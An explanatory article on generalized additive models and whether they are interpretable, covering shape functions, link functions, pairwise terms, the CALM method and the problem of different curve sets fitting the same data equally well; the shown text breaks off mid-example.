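# Are generalized additive models interpretable? Transparent structure and human understanding

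## What a generalized additive model is and two meanings of interpretable

A generalized additive model (GAM) predicts an outcome by adding up a separate contribution from each input, with each contribution following its own curve. A GAM for the risk of dying in hospital might have separate curves for age, blood pressure and breathing rate. Hastie and Tibshirani named the class in *Generalized Additive Models* (1986) and gave a general method for fitting it. Analysts have since used GAMs in finance, geology, environmental studies, energy and healthcare, according to the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019).

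Each curve depends on only one input, so an analyst can draw the whole model as a set of plots. Most writers on machine learning therefore call GAMs interpretable, along with linear regression and small decision trees, and contrast them with "black boxes" such as deep neural networks. GAMs also predict well. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. The explainable boosting machine, a modern kind of GAM, was at or near the top for predicting numerical quantities and had a slight edge in classification.

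The meaning of "interpretable" is less settled. It can mean that the model's arithmetic can be inspected, or that people who look at the plots form correct beliefs about the model. The form of a GAM guarantees that it is interpretable in the first sense, but only tests on readers can show whether it is interpretable in the second.

### From coefficients to curves

Ordinary linear regression predicts the average outcome as a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs:

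E[y] = b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + … + bD·xD

Here y is the outcome, E[y] is its expected (average) value for cases with the given inputs, x1 to xD are the D inputs, and b0 is the constant. Each of the other coefficients is a slope. If b1 belongs to age, one more year of age adds b1 to the prediction, and it adds the same amount between 30 and 31 as between 80 and 81. For many outcomes that is plainly wrong. Hastie and Tibshirani kept the sum but put a curve in place of each straight line, and the analyst does not have to choose the form of the curve in advance:

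g(E[y]) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fD(xD)

The functions f1 to fD are called shape functions, or often "risk functions" in clinical papers. By convention, the fitting procedure shifts each one up or down so that its average over the data is zero, and adjusts b0 to compensate. A positive value of f1 therefore raises the prediction relative to the base, and a negative value lowers it.

The symbol g is the link function, a fixed transformation that connects the summed score on the right to the quantity of interest on the left. For a numerical outcome, such as days spent in hospital, g can leave its input unchanged, so the sum is the prediction. For a yes-or-no outcome, E[y] is a probability p, and the usual g is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, smaller probabilities have negative log-odds and larger ones positive. Hastie and Tibshirani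 preferred this scale for two reasons. A sum of curves can be any number, and so can log-odds, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. The background risk of a population also enters as an added constant, which suits medical work, where the background rate is often known and the question is what modifies it. A score s converts back to a probability through the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

Hastie and Tibshirani avoided fitting one flexible function of all the inputs together because of the "curse of dimensionality". A flexible method estimates a patient's outcome by averaging over similar patients. There are plenty of these when there is only one input, but with ten inputs hardly anyone is similar on all ten, so the method has to include patients who are not much alike, and the estimate gets worse. An additive model only needs patients who are similar on one input at a time. Hastie and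 Tibshirani acknowledged that an additive model may be the wrong shape for the data, but hoped that the resulting error would be smaller than the error from averaging over dissimilar patients.

One of their examples used data on 306 patients who had surgery for breast cancer at the University of Chicago's Billings Hospital between 1958 and 1970. The outcome was survival for five years or longer. There were three inputs (age, year of operation and the number of lymph nodes in the armpit with signs of cancer), so the fitted model was a constant and three plots. With straight lines for all three inputs, the model accounted for 7% of the deviance, a measure of misfit that plays the role of squared error for yes-or-no outcomes. With curves it accounted for 13%. Other statisticians had worked out a formula by hand from diagnostic plots, which accounted for 15%, and its terms looked much like the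 automatically fitted curves. That formula uses a logarithm of the node count, so the first few affected nodes change the score far more than later ones, which a straight line can't express.

### A worked score

An invented GAM for the risk of death during a hospital stay has a base score b0 of −2.5. A patient for whom every curve is at zero would have this score, which corresponds to a risk of 7.6%. Another patient is 81 years old, breathes 28 times a minute and has a systolic blood pressure of 135. To find the contribution of age, the reader finds 81 on the horizontal axis of the age plot and reads the curve's height at that point off the vertical axis, which gives +0.8. The other two plots work the same way.

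| Input | Patient's value | Height of the curve | Score so far | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base score | | | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| Age | 81 years | +0.8 | −1.7 | 15.4% |
| Breathing rate | 28 per minute | +0.6 | −1.1 | 25.0% |
| Systolic blood pressure | 135 mmHg | −0.3 | −1.4 | 19.8% |

The final score is −2.5 + 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.3 = −1.4, which corresponds to a risk of about 20%. The model does no other computation, so anyone with the three plots and the constant can reproduce its prediction for any patient, as precisely as they can read the plots.

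The contributions are fixed amounts only on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale, the effect of a step depends on the score before it. In the last column, the step for age raised the risk by about 8 percentage points and the step for breathing rate raised it by about 9.5, even though age contributed more to the score (0.8 against 0.6). If the two were added in the opposite order, breathing rate would raise the risk by about 5 points and age by about 12.

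Some outcomes depend on combinations of inputs, as when low blood pressure matters much more in a patient who is also breathing fast. A sum of single-input curves cannot express this, so analysts often add a few pairwise terms, which are functions of two inputs together. A GAM with pairwise terms is called a GA2M. Each pairwise term is plotted as a heatmap (a grid whose colours show the contribution of each pair of values) instead of a curve, so a reader can no longer find everything about an input in that term in one plot.

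### How the curves come about

The oldest method for finding the curves is backfitting, which Hastie and Tibshirani credited to Friedman and Stuetzle. It starts with every curve flat at zero. For the first input, it subtracts the constant and the current values of all the other curves from each observed outcome, then draws a smooth line through the remainders, plotted against that input. This line becomes the new f1. The procedure does the same for each of the other inputs and keeps cycling through them all until the error stops falling. For yes-or-no outcomes, this loop runs inside an outer one that repeatedly rescales and reweights the data.

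Any method that draws a smooth line through a scatter of points can be used to fit the curves. Hastie and Tibshirani used "running lines", which fit a short straight line through the neighbours of each point, and remarked that splines should work as well or better but need more computation. Splines, which are curves made of polynomial pieces joined end to end, later became the standard choice in statistics. The usual way to fit them minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for wiggliness, which is a number λ times the integral of the squared second derivative of each curve. A very large λ forces every curve into a straight line, while a small one lets the curve follow individual data points closely. Current software picks λ automatically.

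In *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012) argued for building the curves from decision trees. A tree that uses only age and has two to four leaves splits the age range into two to four intervals and assigns a constant to each. Their boosting algorithm cycles through the inputs. For each input, it fits such a tree, or an average of many, to the model's remaining errors and adds the result to that input's curve, whereas backfitting would replace the curve with a new one. After many rounds, the sum of these trees can follow almost any shape, including a sudden jump. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) grew out of this work.

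*Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2021) then gave each input its own small neural network and trained all the networks together. A neural additive model (NAM) is still a GAM, because each network takes only one input. After training, each network is in effect a lookup table from input values to contributions, and it can be plotted like any other shape function. Splines tend to give smooth curves and trees give stepped ones, so the choice of method affects what a reader sees even when accuracy hardly changes.

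### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

People called such models interpretable before there was any agreement on what the word meant. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objected that researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the term, and he distinguished three properties they might mean.

*Simulatability* is the strictest. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The three-curve hospital model probably qualifies if the person may use a calculator for the last step, but a model with sixty curves does not. Lipton declined to put a number on "reasonable", but he insisted that no type of model is automatically simulatable, and that a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Shedding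 Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) sets the limit for a person of normal cognition at a linear regression with two variables or a decision tree two levels deep. Almost no useful GAM would meet that standard. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* is more lenient and makes the answer depend on the GAM's link function and on whether its curves and interactions are simple enough for people to handle.

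*Decomposability* requires that each input, parameter and calculation have its own intuitive explanation. Lipton equated this with what Lou and colleagues called intelligibility, and it is the sense in which GAMs have their strongest claim to being interpretable. Billa and colleagues classify EBMs as decomposable rather than simulatable because a reader can look at each shape function separately, even though the fitting is computationally complex. Lipton gave two warnings. First, the inputs themselves must be meaningful, so a model built on anonymous or heavily processed variables is not decomposable, however simple its form. Second, a part that looks intuitive may be fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

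*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For linear regression, training provably reaches a single best solution. GAMs share a formula but differ in this respect. With λ fixed, fitting a spline GAM to a numerical outcome is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. But Lou and colleagues saw some runs of tree-based backfitting diverge or fail to terminate on classification problems, and neural additive models have the same lack of guarantees that Lipton noted in deep learning generally. These differences matter to a reader of the finished plots only if another run would have produced different plots.

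### Structural transparency and human comprehensibility

Lipton's wording of decomposability combines two requirements. The model must divide into separate parts, and those parts must be "intuitive", which refers to a person's understanding. It helps to name the two requirements separately.

A model has *structural transparency* if one can display its exact computation part by part. A GAM has it because the constant, the plots and the link function make up the whole model. *Human comprehensibility* is the degree to which actual readers draw correct conclusions from that display, and it depends on who is reading and what they want to find out. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) makes much the same distinction, reserving "interpretable" for models that give a person functional understanding as well as a view of the mechanism.

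Papers on GAMs often move from claims about a model's structure to claims about human understanding without saying so. Agarwal and colleagues write that the plots are "an exact description" of how the model computes a prediction, which is true by construction. In the next sentence they write that a decision-maker can easily interpret such models and understand exactly how they reach decisions. This second claim is about people, and the support they offer is that they checked the behaviour of one model, trained on intensive-care records, with a doctor. Lou and colleagues rated the intelligibility of model types with plus signs, giving three to linear models, two to GAMs and one to unrestricted models such as large ensembles of trees. Their experiments measured predictive accuracy. The ratings record the judgement of three computer scientists, which may well be sound but is not based on tests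 of how well readers understand the models.

A model's structural transparency does not guarantee that people can understand it. If we kept adding inputs to the hospital model until it had three hundred curves, it would be just as structurally transparent as before, since each plot would still be a true and complete account of its own part. But hardly anyone could say what the model does with a given patient. Lou and colleagues concede that even linear models stop being intelligible when they have hundreds of terms.

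Even a small GAM with a transparent structure can be misunderstood. A reader may wrongly take +0.8 to mean "8 points more risk", or suppose that it means the same change in risk for every patient, even though the plot is exact. How well people understand numbers depends heavily on format. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* cites a study in which people estimated outcomes correctly 10% of the time when they got the information as probabilities, and 46% of the time when they got it as natural frequencies ("so many out of a hundred"). The accuracy of a GAM's plots therefore does not show that readers will understand them. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, also urge caution in calling these models interpretable, mainly because different sets of curves can fit the same data about equally well.

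Structural transparency still has value. The usual alternative is to train a black box and then explain it with a second, simpler model that approximates it. A reader can understand that explanation perfectly and still be wrong about the black box because the approximation is inaccurate. This error cannot occur with a GAM. The remaining mistakes are misreading the plots and taking a fact about the model for a fact about the world.

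The two properties call for different evidence. Mathematical argument can establish what the additive form guarantees for every GAM, but not how well readers understand it. Comparisons of algorithms on the same data can show whether equally accurate GAMs produce the same curves. Testing readers' understanding requires experiments. *Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020) gives a useful ranking from Doshi-Velez and Kim, in which tests with experts on the real task arguably give the strongest evidence, tests with lay people on simplified tasks give less, and formal stand-ins, such as counting a model's terms, involve no people. A controlled experiment with lay people can isolate the effect of a display, but its result may not carry over to a hospital ward. A study of doctors or data scientists is closer to real use, but usually has fewer participants and looser controls.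 A case report can establish that someone found a fault by reading a curve, but not how many faults other readers looked at and missed.

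## What additive structure guarantees, and where the guarantee stops

In 2012, Lou and colleagues defined an interpretable model as one whose users can understand the contribution of each input. Their definition allows the relation between an input and the outcome to be as complicated as the data require, and excludes only complex interactions between inputs. Most of the case for GAMs depends on the short piece of algebra that makes them satisfy this definition.

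### The difference property

Before the link function comes in, a GAM's score is the constant b0 plus one term for each of the D inputs. Now change input j from a to b and leave every other input alone. The constant and the other D − 1 terms are the same in both scores, so they cancel in the subtraction:

change in score = fj(b) − fj(a)

The other inputs do not appear on the right-hand side. Suppose the age curve in the hospital example is +0.1 at age 60 and +0.8 at age 81. An 81-year-old then scores 0.7 higher than a 60-year-old with the same breathing rate and blood pressure, whatever those values are. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, describe this as a trait of the whole family, from the original splines to neural networks. The way the software centres the curves does not matter either, because a constant added to fj cancels out of the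 difference.

Conversely, any model in which the effect of changing one input never depends on the others is a GAM. If we start from a fixed reference case and change its inputs one at a time to match another case, each change moves the score by an amount that depends only on that input, so the final score is a constant plus one function per input. A model that captures an interaction must therefore violate the difference property somewhere.

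### What the property is good for

Software can draw one curve per input for a black box too. A partial dependence plot, for example, sets one input to a series of values and averages the model's predictions over all the cases in the data at each value. If a higher value raises the prediction for half the cases and lowers it for the rest, the averaged curve can be flat even though the input matters in every case. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) calls this problem aggregation bias. GAM plots avoid it because a given change in one input shifts every case's score by the same amount, so a single curve is exact for all of them.

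General questions about the model's behavior are easy to answer for the same reason. If the age curve never falls, the model never gives an older patient a lower risk than a younger one who is otherwise identical. An analyst would have to check every combination of the other inputs to establish this for an unrestricted model. With ten inputs at ten levels each, an unrestricted model can have ten billion separate values, while a GAM has a hundred curve heights and a constant.

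*An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) argues that clinicians often have no time to verify an explanation for every prediction, but can validate a transparent model once, before anyone uses it, and then rely on its output. The difference property supports this argument, because a curve that a doctor has approved affects every later patient's score in the same way. But the property does not guarantee a plausible total. If the true risks do not add, ten plausible curves can produce an implausible score for a patient who is extreme on several inputs at once.

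An analyst can also edit the model. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained GAMs with pairwise terms on hospital records. They proposed that an expert could delete a misleading term, such as the one that made asthma look protective in pneumonia, or redraw it by hand. Repairing a neural network usually means changing the data and training again, and nobody can be sure what else has changed.

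Deleting a curve works well because each curve averages zero over the training data. Caruana and colleagues conclude that removing one introduces no bias into the predictions. This is exactly true for the score, whose average doesn't change, but only approximately true for probabilities. Suppose a curve adds 1 to the scores of half the patients and subtracts 1 from the other half, and all of them would otherwise score −2.2. Their average risk is 13.5% with the curve and 10.0% without it. An analyst who deletes a strong curve should therefore readjust the constant.

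The additive form is also familiar to many people who would use it. Doctors have long used severity scores that add up points for age, blood pressure and other factors. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* gives this familiarity as one reason to model patient risk with GAMs, and cites the intensive-care scores SAPS II and APACHE II. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) classifies such scoring systems as a kind of linear model, and linear models as a kind of GAM.

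Addition makes single predictions easy to break down, even when the model is too large to read whole. Caruana and colleagues built a model with 4,456 terms to predict hospital readmission within 30 days, using 3,956 inputs and data from 195,901 patients. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, they sorted the terms by how much each added to the score. The four largest were counts of earlier hospital stays over the patient's lifetime and over the last twelve, six and three months, and each added between 0.21 and 0.31. They report that fewer than a hundred terms usually matter for any one patient, which is still a long list.

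### The link function

The guarantee applies to the score. On the probability scale, as in the hospital example, the effect of a step depends on the starting probability and can vary a lot.

| Risk before | Risk after adding 1 to the log-odds | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 |
| 20% | 40.5% | 20.5 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 95% | 98.1% | 3.1 |

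The effect of the step on the probability depends on all the other inputs, because the patient's risk before the step, p, depends on them. For small steps, the change in probability is roughly p(1 − p) times the change in score. This multiplier is 0.25 at a risk of 50% and about 0.05 at a risk of 5%, so the same short stretch of curve changes the probability about five times as much for a patient at 50% as for one at 5%.

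Part of the guarantee still holds after the conversion. A higher score always means a higher probability, so where a curve rises, the predicted risk rises for every patient. Adding 1 to the log-odds also multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by e, about 2.72, in every row of the table. But few people think in odds, and even specialists can make mistakes with them. In the readmission study, another patient's six largest terms were all for drugs, mostly for cancer or the side effects of its treatment, and together they added 1.54 to the score. Caruana and colleagues wrote that these terms triple the patient's odds of readmission, but adding 1.54 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e to the power 1.54, or about 4.7.

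The units can differ as well. Hegselmann and colleagues labelled the risk axis for their doctors in base-10 logarithms, so adding 1 multiplies the odds by ten and raises a 5% risk to 34%. Two plots with the same curve and the same numbers on the axis can therefore describe quite different models.

*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) tested this difficulty in a user study. Participants saw a logistic regression with two inputs next to a linearised version of it, and predicted whether each model's output would rise or fall when one input changed, and by how much. The paper concluded that, on at least this definition of interpretability, logistic models give "limited and misleading explanations". Logistic regression is the simplest GAM for yes-or-no outcomes, so more flexible GAMs have the same problem.

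*Rethinking Log Odds* (2022) proposes a linearised additive model as a remedy. Its curves add up on the probability scale, so the difference property applies to probabilities directly. The paper notes that the idea is old, since analysts fitted ordinary linear regression to yes-or-no outcomes before efficient methods for logistic regression existed. However, the sum of the curves can fall below 0 or rise above 1. The model then has to clip it to that range, and where it does, the effect of one input depends on the others again.

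At the opposite extreme, some methods learn the link function from the data along with the curves. Lou and colleagues left these methods out of their 2012 comparison because a complicated link makes the curves hard to interpret. The same algebra holds under any link, but it helps little if the reader cannot convert the score into something meaningful.

### Pairwise terms

A plain GAM loses accuracy by leaving out interactions, and Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) introduced the GA2M in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* to recover it. They illustrated what counts as an interaction with the function log(x1²·x3) + x2·x3. A GAM can represent the first term exactly, even though it multiplies x1² by x3, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. Only x2 and x3 interact, because the effect of raising x2 depends on the value of x3.

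The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of inputs. D inputs make D(D − 1)/2 pairs, since each input can pair with D − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. Hegselmann and colleagues used 34 inputs, which make 561 pairs. An earlier benchmark on the same intensive-care records had used 714 inputs, which would make 254,541. In *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026) could not train neural GAMs with all pairs when there were more than a hundred inputs, and they remark that so many functions would also be unmanageable to look at.

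In practice, a GA2M therefore includes only selected pairs. FAST, the selection method of Lou and colleagues, starts from the errors that remain after fitting the single-input curves. For each pair of inputs, it divides the plane into four rectangles, with one cut along each input, and predicts the average remaining error in each rectangle. It tries every position for the cuts and ranks the pair by how much the best cuts reduce the squared error. The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues kept 10 of 1,035 possible pairs. Hegselmann and colleagues kept 34 of 561, and the chance that their model ranked a patient who died above one who survived fell only from 85.2% to 85.0%.

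Selection makes the model smaller, but a single pair is enough to break the difference property. In a GA2M, moving input j from a to b gives

change in score = fj(b) − fj(a) + Σ [fjk(b, xk) − fjk(a, xk)]

where the sum runs over every input k that shares a pairwise term with j. The change now depends on the values of those partners. The damage is limited, since an input without pairwise terms keeps the property in full, and an analyst who knows the partners' values can still compute the change exactly.

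Researchers disagree about how much pairwise terms reduce a GAM's interpretability. In 2012 Lou and colleagues expected that these terms might preserve "some of the intelligibility" of a GAM. A year later they called a model with such terms "still intelligible" because a heatmap can display any function of two inputs. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) likewise counts GA2Ms as interpretable because a reader can examine each term. Radenovic and colleagues concede that pairwise terms sacrifice some interpretability for accuracy, and *BAM* (2026) argues that these terms can have complex shapes that make the model hard to interpret intuitively. *BAM* therefore forces each pairwise function into an elliptical form that a few parameters can describe.

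*Interpretability-by-Design* makes the more precise complaint that a GA2M loses both the single contribution and the single plot for each input. If the pairwise term for hour and temperature adds 40 to a prediction, nothing in the model determines how much of the 40 belongs to the hour. Any split, such as equal halves, has to come from a rule outside the model. An input also has no single plot, because its effect is spread over its own curve and every heatmap in which it appears.

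Its example is a model of hourly bike rentals, trained on 17,379 hours of records. In the GA2M, the effect of the hour of day is spread over a curve and seven heatmaps. To see how rentals change between 8 and 10 in the morning, a reader must look up two heights on the curve and two cells on each heatmap, and the answer holds only for days with those values of the other seven inputs. The example suits the argument because few inputs interact with so many others. Across the regression datasets in the paper, the software selected about 14 pairs per model.

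The model is still structurally transparent. The eight terms are exact, and a program could add them up for a chosen day and draw one curve for the hour. But the contribution of an individual input, which Lou and colleagues asked for in 2012, is lost.

### Several curves per input

*Interpretability-by-Design* handles interactions differently, with the conditionally additive local model (CALM). An input with interactions gets several curves instead of a heatmap, and a simple rule determines which curve applies. In the bike model, the hour has one curve for working days, with peaks at the morning and evening commute, and another for days off, with a broad hump around midday. At 8 am the contribution is +246 rentals on a working day and −122 on a day off. Temperature has separate curves for day and night, while humidity has a single curve because it has no interactions.

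Training first fits an accurate black box, by default a large set of boosted trees. For each input, it then measures how much the black box's response to that input varies from case to case, and looks for conditions on the other inputs that reduce this variation. These conditions form a decision tree, by default at most two levels deep, so each input has at most four curves. Training keeps only the trees that clearly help to reproduce the black box. Finally, it fits all the curves to the data together, each on the cases where it applies.

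The paper compares the answers from CALM and a GA2M to three questions about the hour. A reader can get all three answers from a single curve in a plain GAM, but each answer is the same for working days and days off, and wrong for both.

| Question about the hour | CALM | GA2M |
|---|---|---|
| What does 8 am contribute on a working day? | +246 | No single value |
| How does the prediction change from 8 to 10 am? | −353 on working days, +134 on days off | Mostly between −430 and −257 on working days, and between +54 and +215 on days off |
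| Does it fall every hour from 6 to 11 pm? | Yes | On 97% of working days and 78% of days off |

CALM's answers describe the CALM model exactly, but they aren't necessarily better descriptions of bike rentals. The spread in the GA2M column may reflect real differences between warm and cold days that CALM ignores. On 24 real datasets, CALM was never less accurate than a GAM, but a GA2M beat it on 8 of the 14 regression problems and 3 of the 10 classification problems. In an artificial example where the curve for one input depended on the signs of two others, CALM explained 99% of the variance and the GA2M 71%, because no function of two inputs can express a three-way condition. In another, where the interaction was a smooth product of two functions, the GA2M did slightly better, with 97% against 96%. CALM is also smaller, adding about eight curves to a GAM, while the GA2M adds 14 or 15 heatmaps.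 In a user study, the 25 participants answered more questions correctly with CALM's curves.

The difference property must still fail somewhere, and in CALM it fails where a condition switches. The bike model's temperature curve changes between 6 and 7 am, so moving the hour from 6 to 7 changes the prediction through both the hour's own curve and the switch in temperature curves. The hour's curve shows only the first effect. The paper calls the second a hidden jump and marks its position on the hour's plot with a dotted line. There the jump adds between 36 and 334 rentals, depending on the other inputs. If the hour's curve rose by 50 across the line, the prediction would rise by between 86 and 384.

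So a CALM gives a weaker guarantee than a GAM. If an input changes without crossing a dotted line, the score changes by exactly the difference in height along the curve that applies. Crossing a line adds a jump whose size is within known bounds. An arrow on the plot shows whether the jump is always upward, always downward or variable, which is often enough to determine the direction of the total change. But the jumps can be as large as the plotted effects. At 8 am, turning a day off into a working day changes the hour's contribution from −122 to +246, a difference of 368 rentals that the curve for working days does not show. The main limitation given in the paper is that an input that depends on many others gets many curves and dotted lines, which make its plot hard to read.

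### From the model to the world

The difference property compares two scores from one model. It does not predict what would happen if someone changed the input, though the language of papers on GAMs encourages that reading. Lou and colleagues, for example, fitted a GAM to 1,030 samples of concrete and reported that the material depends nearly linearly on cement and in a more complicated way on water and age. The curves show that the model behaves this way, but they are not enough to show that concrete does. A fixed volume of concrete that contains more cement has less room for everything else, so nobody can increase the cement while holding all the other ingredients constant.

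Caruana and colleagues say their readmission model "is not causal", and they leave it to experts to work out why an input goes with high risk. The six drugs that multiplied one patient's predicted odds of readmission by 4.7 included two chemotherapy drugs and a treatment for the nausea they cause. Withholding them would not divide the patient's odds by 4.7. The doses are high because the cancer is severe, and its severity brings the patient back to hospital.

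Treating a curve as the effect of an intervention requires assumptions that the additive form does not supply and that reading off a prediction does not need. Nothing outside the model may influence both the input and the outcome, as severity does here. The intervention must leave the other inputs unchanged, or the analyst must also add up the changes along their curves. And the data must include cases near the combination in question, because the formula fj(b) − fj(a) returns a number for any combination, including ones that never occur. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* lists among the advantages of GAMs that they help analysts reason about changes to treatment thresholds, a use that requires all of these assumptions.

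Zhang and colleagues observe that papers often present learned curves as facts about the real world. They suggest that subject experts may be able to give inputs a causal meaning, which would also help in choosing the inputs. When inputs are correlated, the data alone are often not enough to make that choice.

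## Why the same predictions can come from different curves

A GAM's curves determine its predictions, but different sets of curves can produce the same predictions. Training compares only the total score with the observed outcome, so it never directly measures how much of a patient's score comes from age and how much from breathing rate. Statisticians call a model *non-identifiable* when different versions of its parts fit equally well. This is the main reason Zhang, Martinelli and John urge caution. A simple convention removes some of this ambiguity, but some remains however much data the analyst collects.

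### Shifted curves

For any number c,

f1(x1) + f2(x2) = [f1(x1) + c] + [f2(x2) − c]

Suppose an analyst raises the whole age curve by 1 and lowers the whole blood-pressure curve by 1. Every patient keeps the same score, but an age contribution of −0.3 becomes +0.7, so age now appears to raise that patient's score instead of lowering it. Centring each curve on an average of zero prevents such shifts.

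The position of the zero line then depends on who is in the data. A model trained on all adult admissions may give a 60-year-old a positive contribution for age, while a model trained on patients in a geriatric ward may give a negative one, even if the two age curves have the same shape. Differences in height along a curve are therefore safer to interpret than its sign.

### Overlapping inputs

Centring does not help when the inputs carry overlapping information. *Concurvity* occurs when some function of one input can be approximated by a sum of functions of the others:

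h1(x1) ≈ h2(x2) + … + hD(xD)

An analyst can then add any multiple of h1 to the first curve and subtract the same multiple of h2 to hD from the other curves, leaving the predictions almost unchanged. Medical records often contain variables for which this relationship is exact. The total on the Glasgow Coma Scale, for example, is the sum of its eye, verbal and motor scores, so an analyst can shift part of an effect between the total's curve and the other three without changing the model's predictions.

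In the extreme case, two inputs are identical. If x1 always equals x2 in the data, the models 2x1 + 0x2 and 5x1 − 3x2 both predict twice the shared value. Yet x2 has no effect in the first model, while a higher x2 lowers the prediction in the second. More data in which x1 equals x2 cannot show which model is right. For a new case with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the first model would predict 2 and the second 5. The curves describe each model correctly, but the models' predictions differ only for cases that nobody has observed.

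A table of correlations between the inputs can miss concurvity. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) drew x1 from a normal distribution centred on zero and set x2 to its absolute value. Their correlation is zero because the positive and negative halves cancel, but a V-shaped curve for x1 reproduces x2 perfectly. When the outcome was x2 itself, a neural additive model used both inputs, and their contributions had a correlation of 0.92. More flexible curves therefore make concurvity worse, because they allow one input's contribution to match another's in more ways.

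Zhang, Martinelli and John give a less obvious example, using a simulation that Kovács published in 2022. The simulation has seven inputs, and the outcome is 2·x1² + x5³ + 2·sin(x6) plus random noise. Because x5 is x3² plus a little noise, x3⁶ is a good substitute for x5³. They trained neural additive models on different sets of inputs, with five random seeds for each set.

| Inputs in the model | Average test error |
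|---|---|
| All seven | 0.521 |
| x1, x5, x6 | 0.528 |
| x1, x3, x6 | 0.539 |

The errors varied by about 0.01 between seeds, and noise in the outcome alone accounts for an error of about 0.5. An analyst who did not know the formula would therefore have little reason to prefer x5 to x3. Yet someone reading the model that uses x5 would conclude that x5 matters and never see x3, while someone reading the other model would conclude the reverse. The reader of the x3 model would not be entirely wrong, because x3 does influence the outcome in this simulation, through x5.

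### Penalising concurvity

One remedy is to choose among the equivalent sets of curves during training. Siems and colleagues compute the correlation between the contributions fi(xi) and fj(xj) for each pair of inputs, average the absolute values, multiply this average by a weight the analyst sets, and add the result to the training error. If every correlation reaches zero, exact concurvity is impossible among the non-constant curves. The variance of a sum of uncorrelated contributions is the sum of their variances, so they can add up to a constant only if each of them is constant.

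They tested the penalty on the California Housing data, where the task is to predict house prices in a district. They trained 60 neural additive models with the penalty and 60 without it, each from a different random start. The curves for the number of households and the population largely cancelled each other in the models without the penalty, while both contributions were small in the models with it. The curve for median income, which overlaps little with the other inputs, barely changed. The penalty raised the average test error by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64. Part of the overlap came from the choice of inputs, since total bedrooms, households and population all grow with the size of a district.

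The penalty tends to make the model pick one input from an overlapping pair. When the two inputs were identical, the choice was arbitrary and changed with the random start. When two inputs, x1 and x2, had a correlation of 0.9 and only x1 affected the outcome, the model picked x1 more often. On the housing data, some overlapping inputs were important in one group of runs and unimportant in another. The penalty makes a single model easier to read, and Siems and colleagues found that importance varied less across runs overall. But a reader of one such model cannot tell whether an input dropped out because it was irrelevant or because the model happened to use an overlapping input instead.

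Zhang, Martinelli and John also question whether uncorrelated curves are always understandable. Their example is

min(x1, x2) − 0.1·x1 − 0.1·x2

where the two inputs have a correlation of 0.9. As they raised the penalty, the curves became less correlated but stayed dependent in a nonlinear way, much as x1 and its absolute value are, and the separate contribution of each input was still hard to make out. They suggest a penalty on dependence of any form. But part of the difficulty is in the function itself. They describe the individual effects as sloping downward, because of the two −0.1 terms. Since min(x1, x2) equals half the sum of the inputs minus half the gap between them, the same function is also

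0.4·x1 + 0.4·x2 − 0.5·|x1 − x2|

and now both individual effects slope upward. No penalty on a model without pairwise terms can recover "the" individual effects here until someone has decided what belongs to the interaction.

Fitting methods can agree on a curve even when other curves would fit the data about as well. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) reports that four methods drew nearly the same curves for California Housing where data were plentiful, and different curves where data were sparse. But the correlation between average rooms and average bedrooms was above 0.8, and the paper attributes the agreement on such correlated inputs as much to the methods' shared preference for smooth curves as to the data.

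### Content that moves between curves and heatmaps

Pairwise terms also allow different curves to give the same predictions, because a heatmap can represent anything that a single-input curve can. For example, a heatmap whose values are constant within each row is equivalent to a curve of one input.

Suppose x1 is 1 if a patient breathes fast, x2 is 1 if the patient has low blood pressure, and each is 0 otherwise. A model that adds x1·x2 to the score gives the extra point only to patients with both signs. Its plots could be two flat curves and a heatmap with one non-zero cell, and a reader would conclude from them that neither sign matters alone.

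Now suppose that the four combinations are equally common. The average of x1·x2 is 0.25. Among patients who breathe fast it is 0.5, which is 0.25 above the overall average, and among the others it is 0, which is 0.25 below. The same holds for blood pressure. If the curves represent these averages, the heatmap only has to supply the remainder:

| Fast breathing | Low blood pressure | Constant | Breathing curve | Pressure curve | Heatmap | Total |
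|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 1 |

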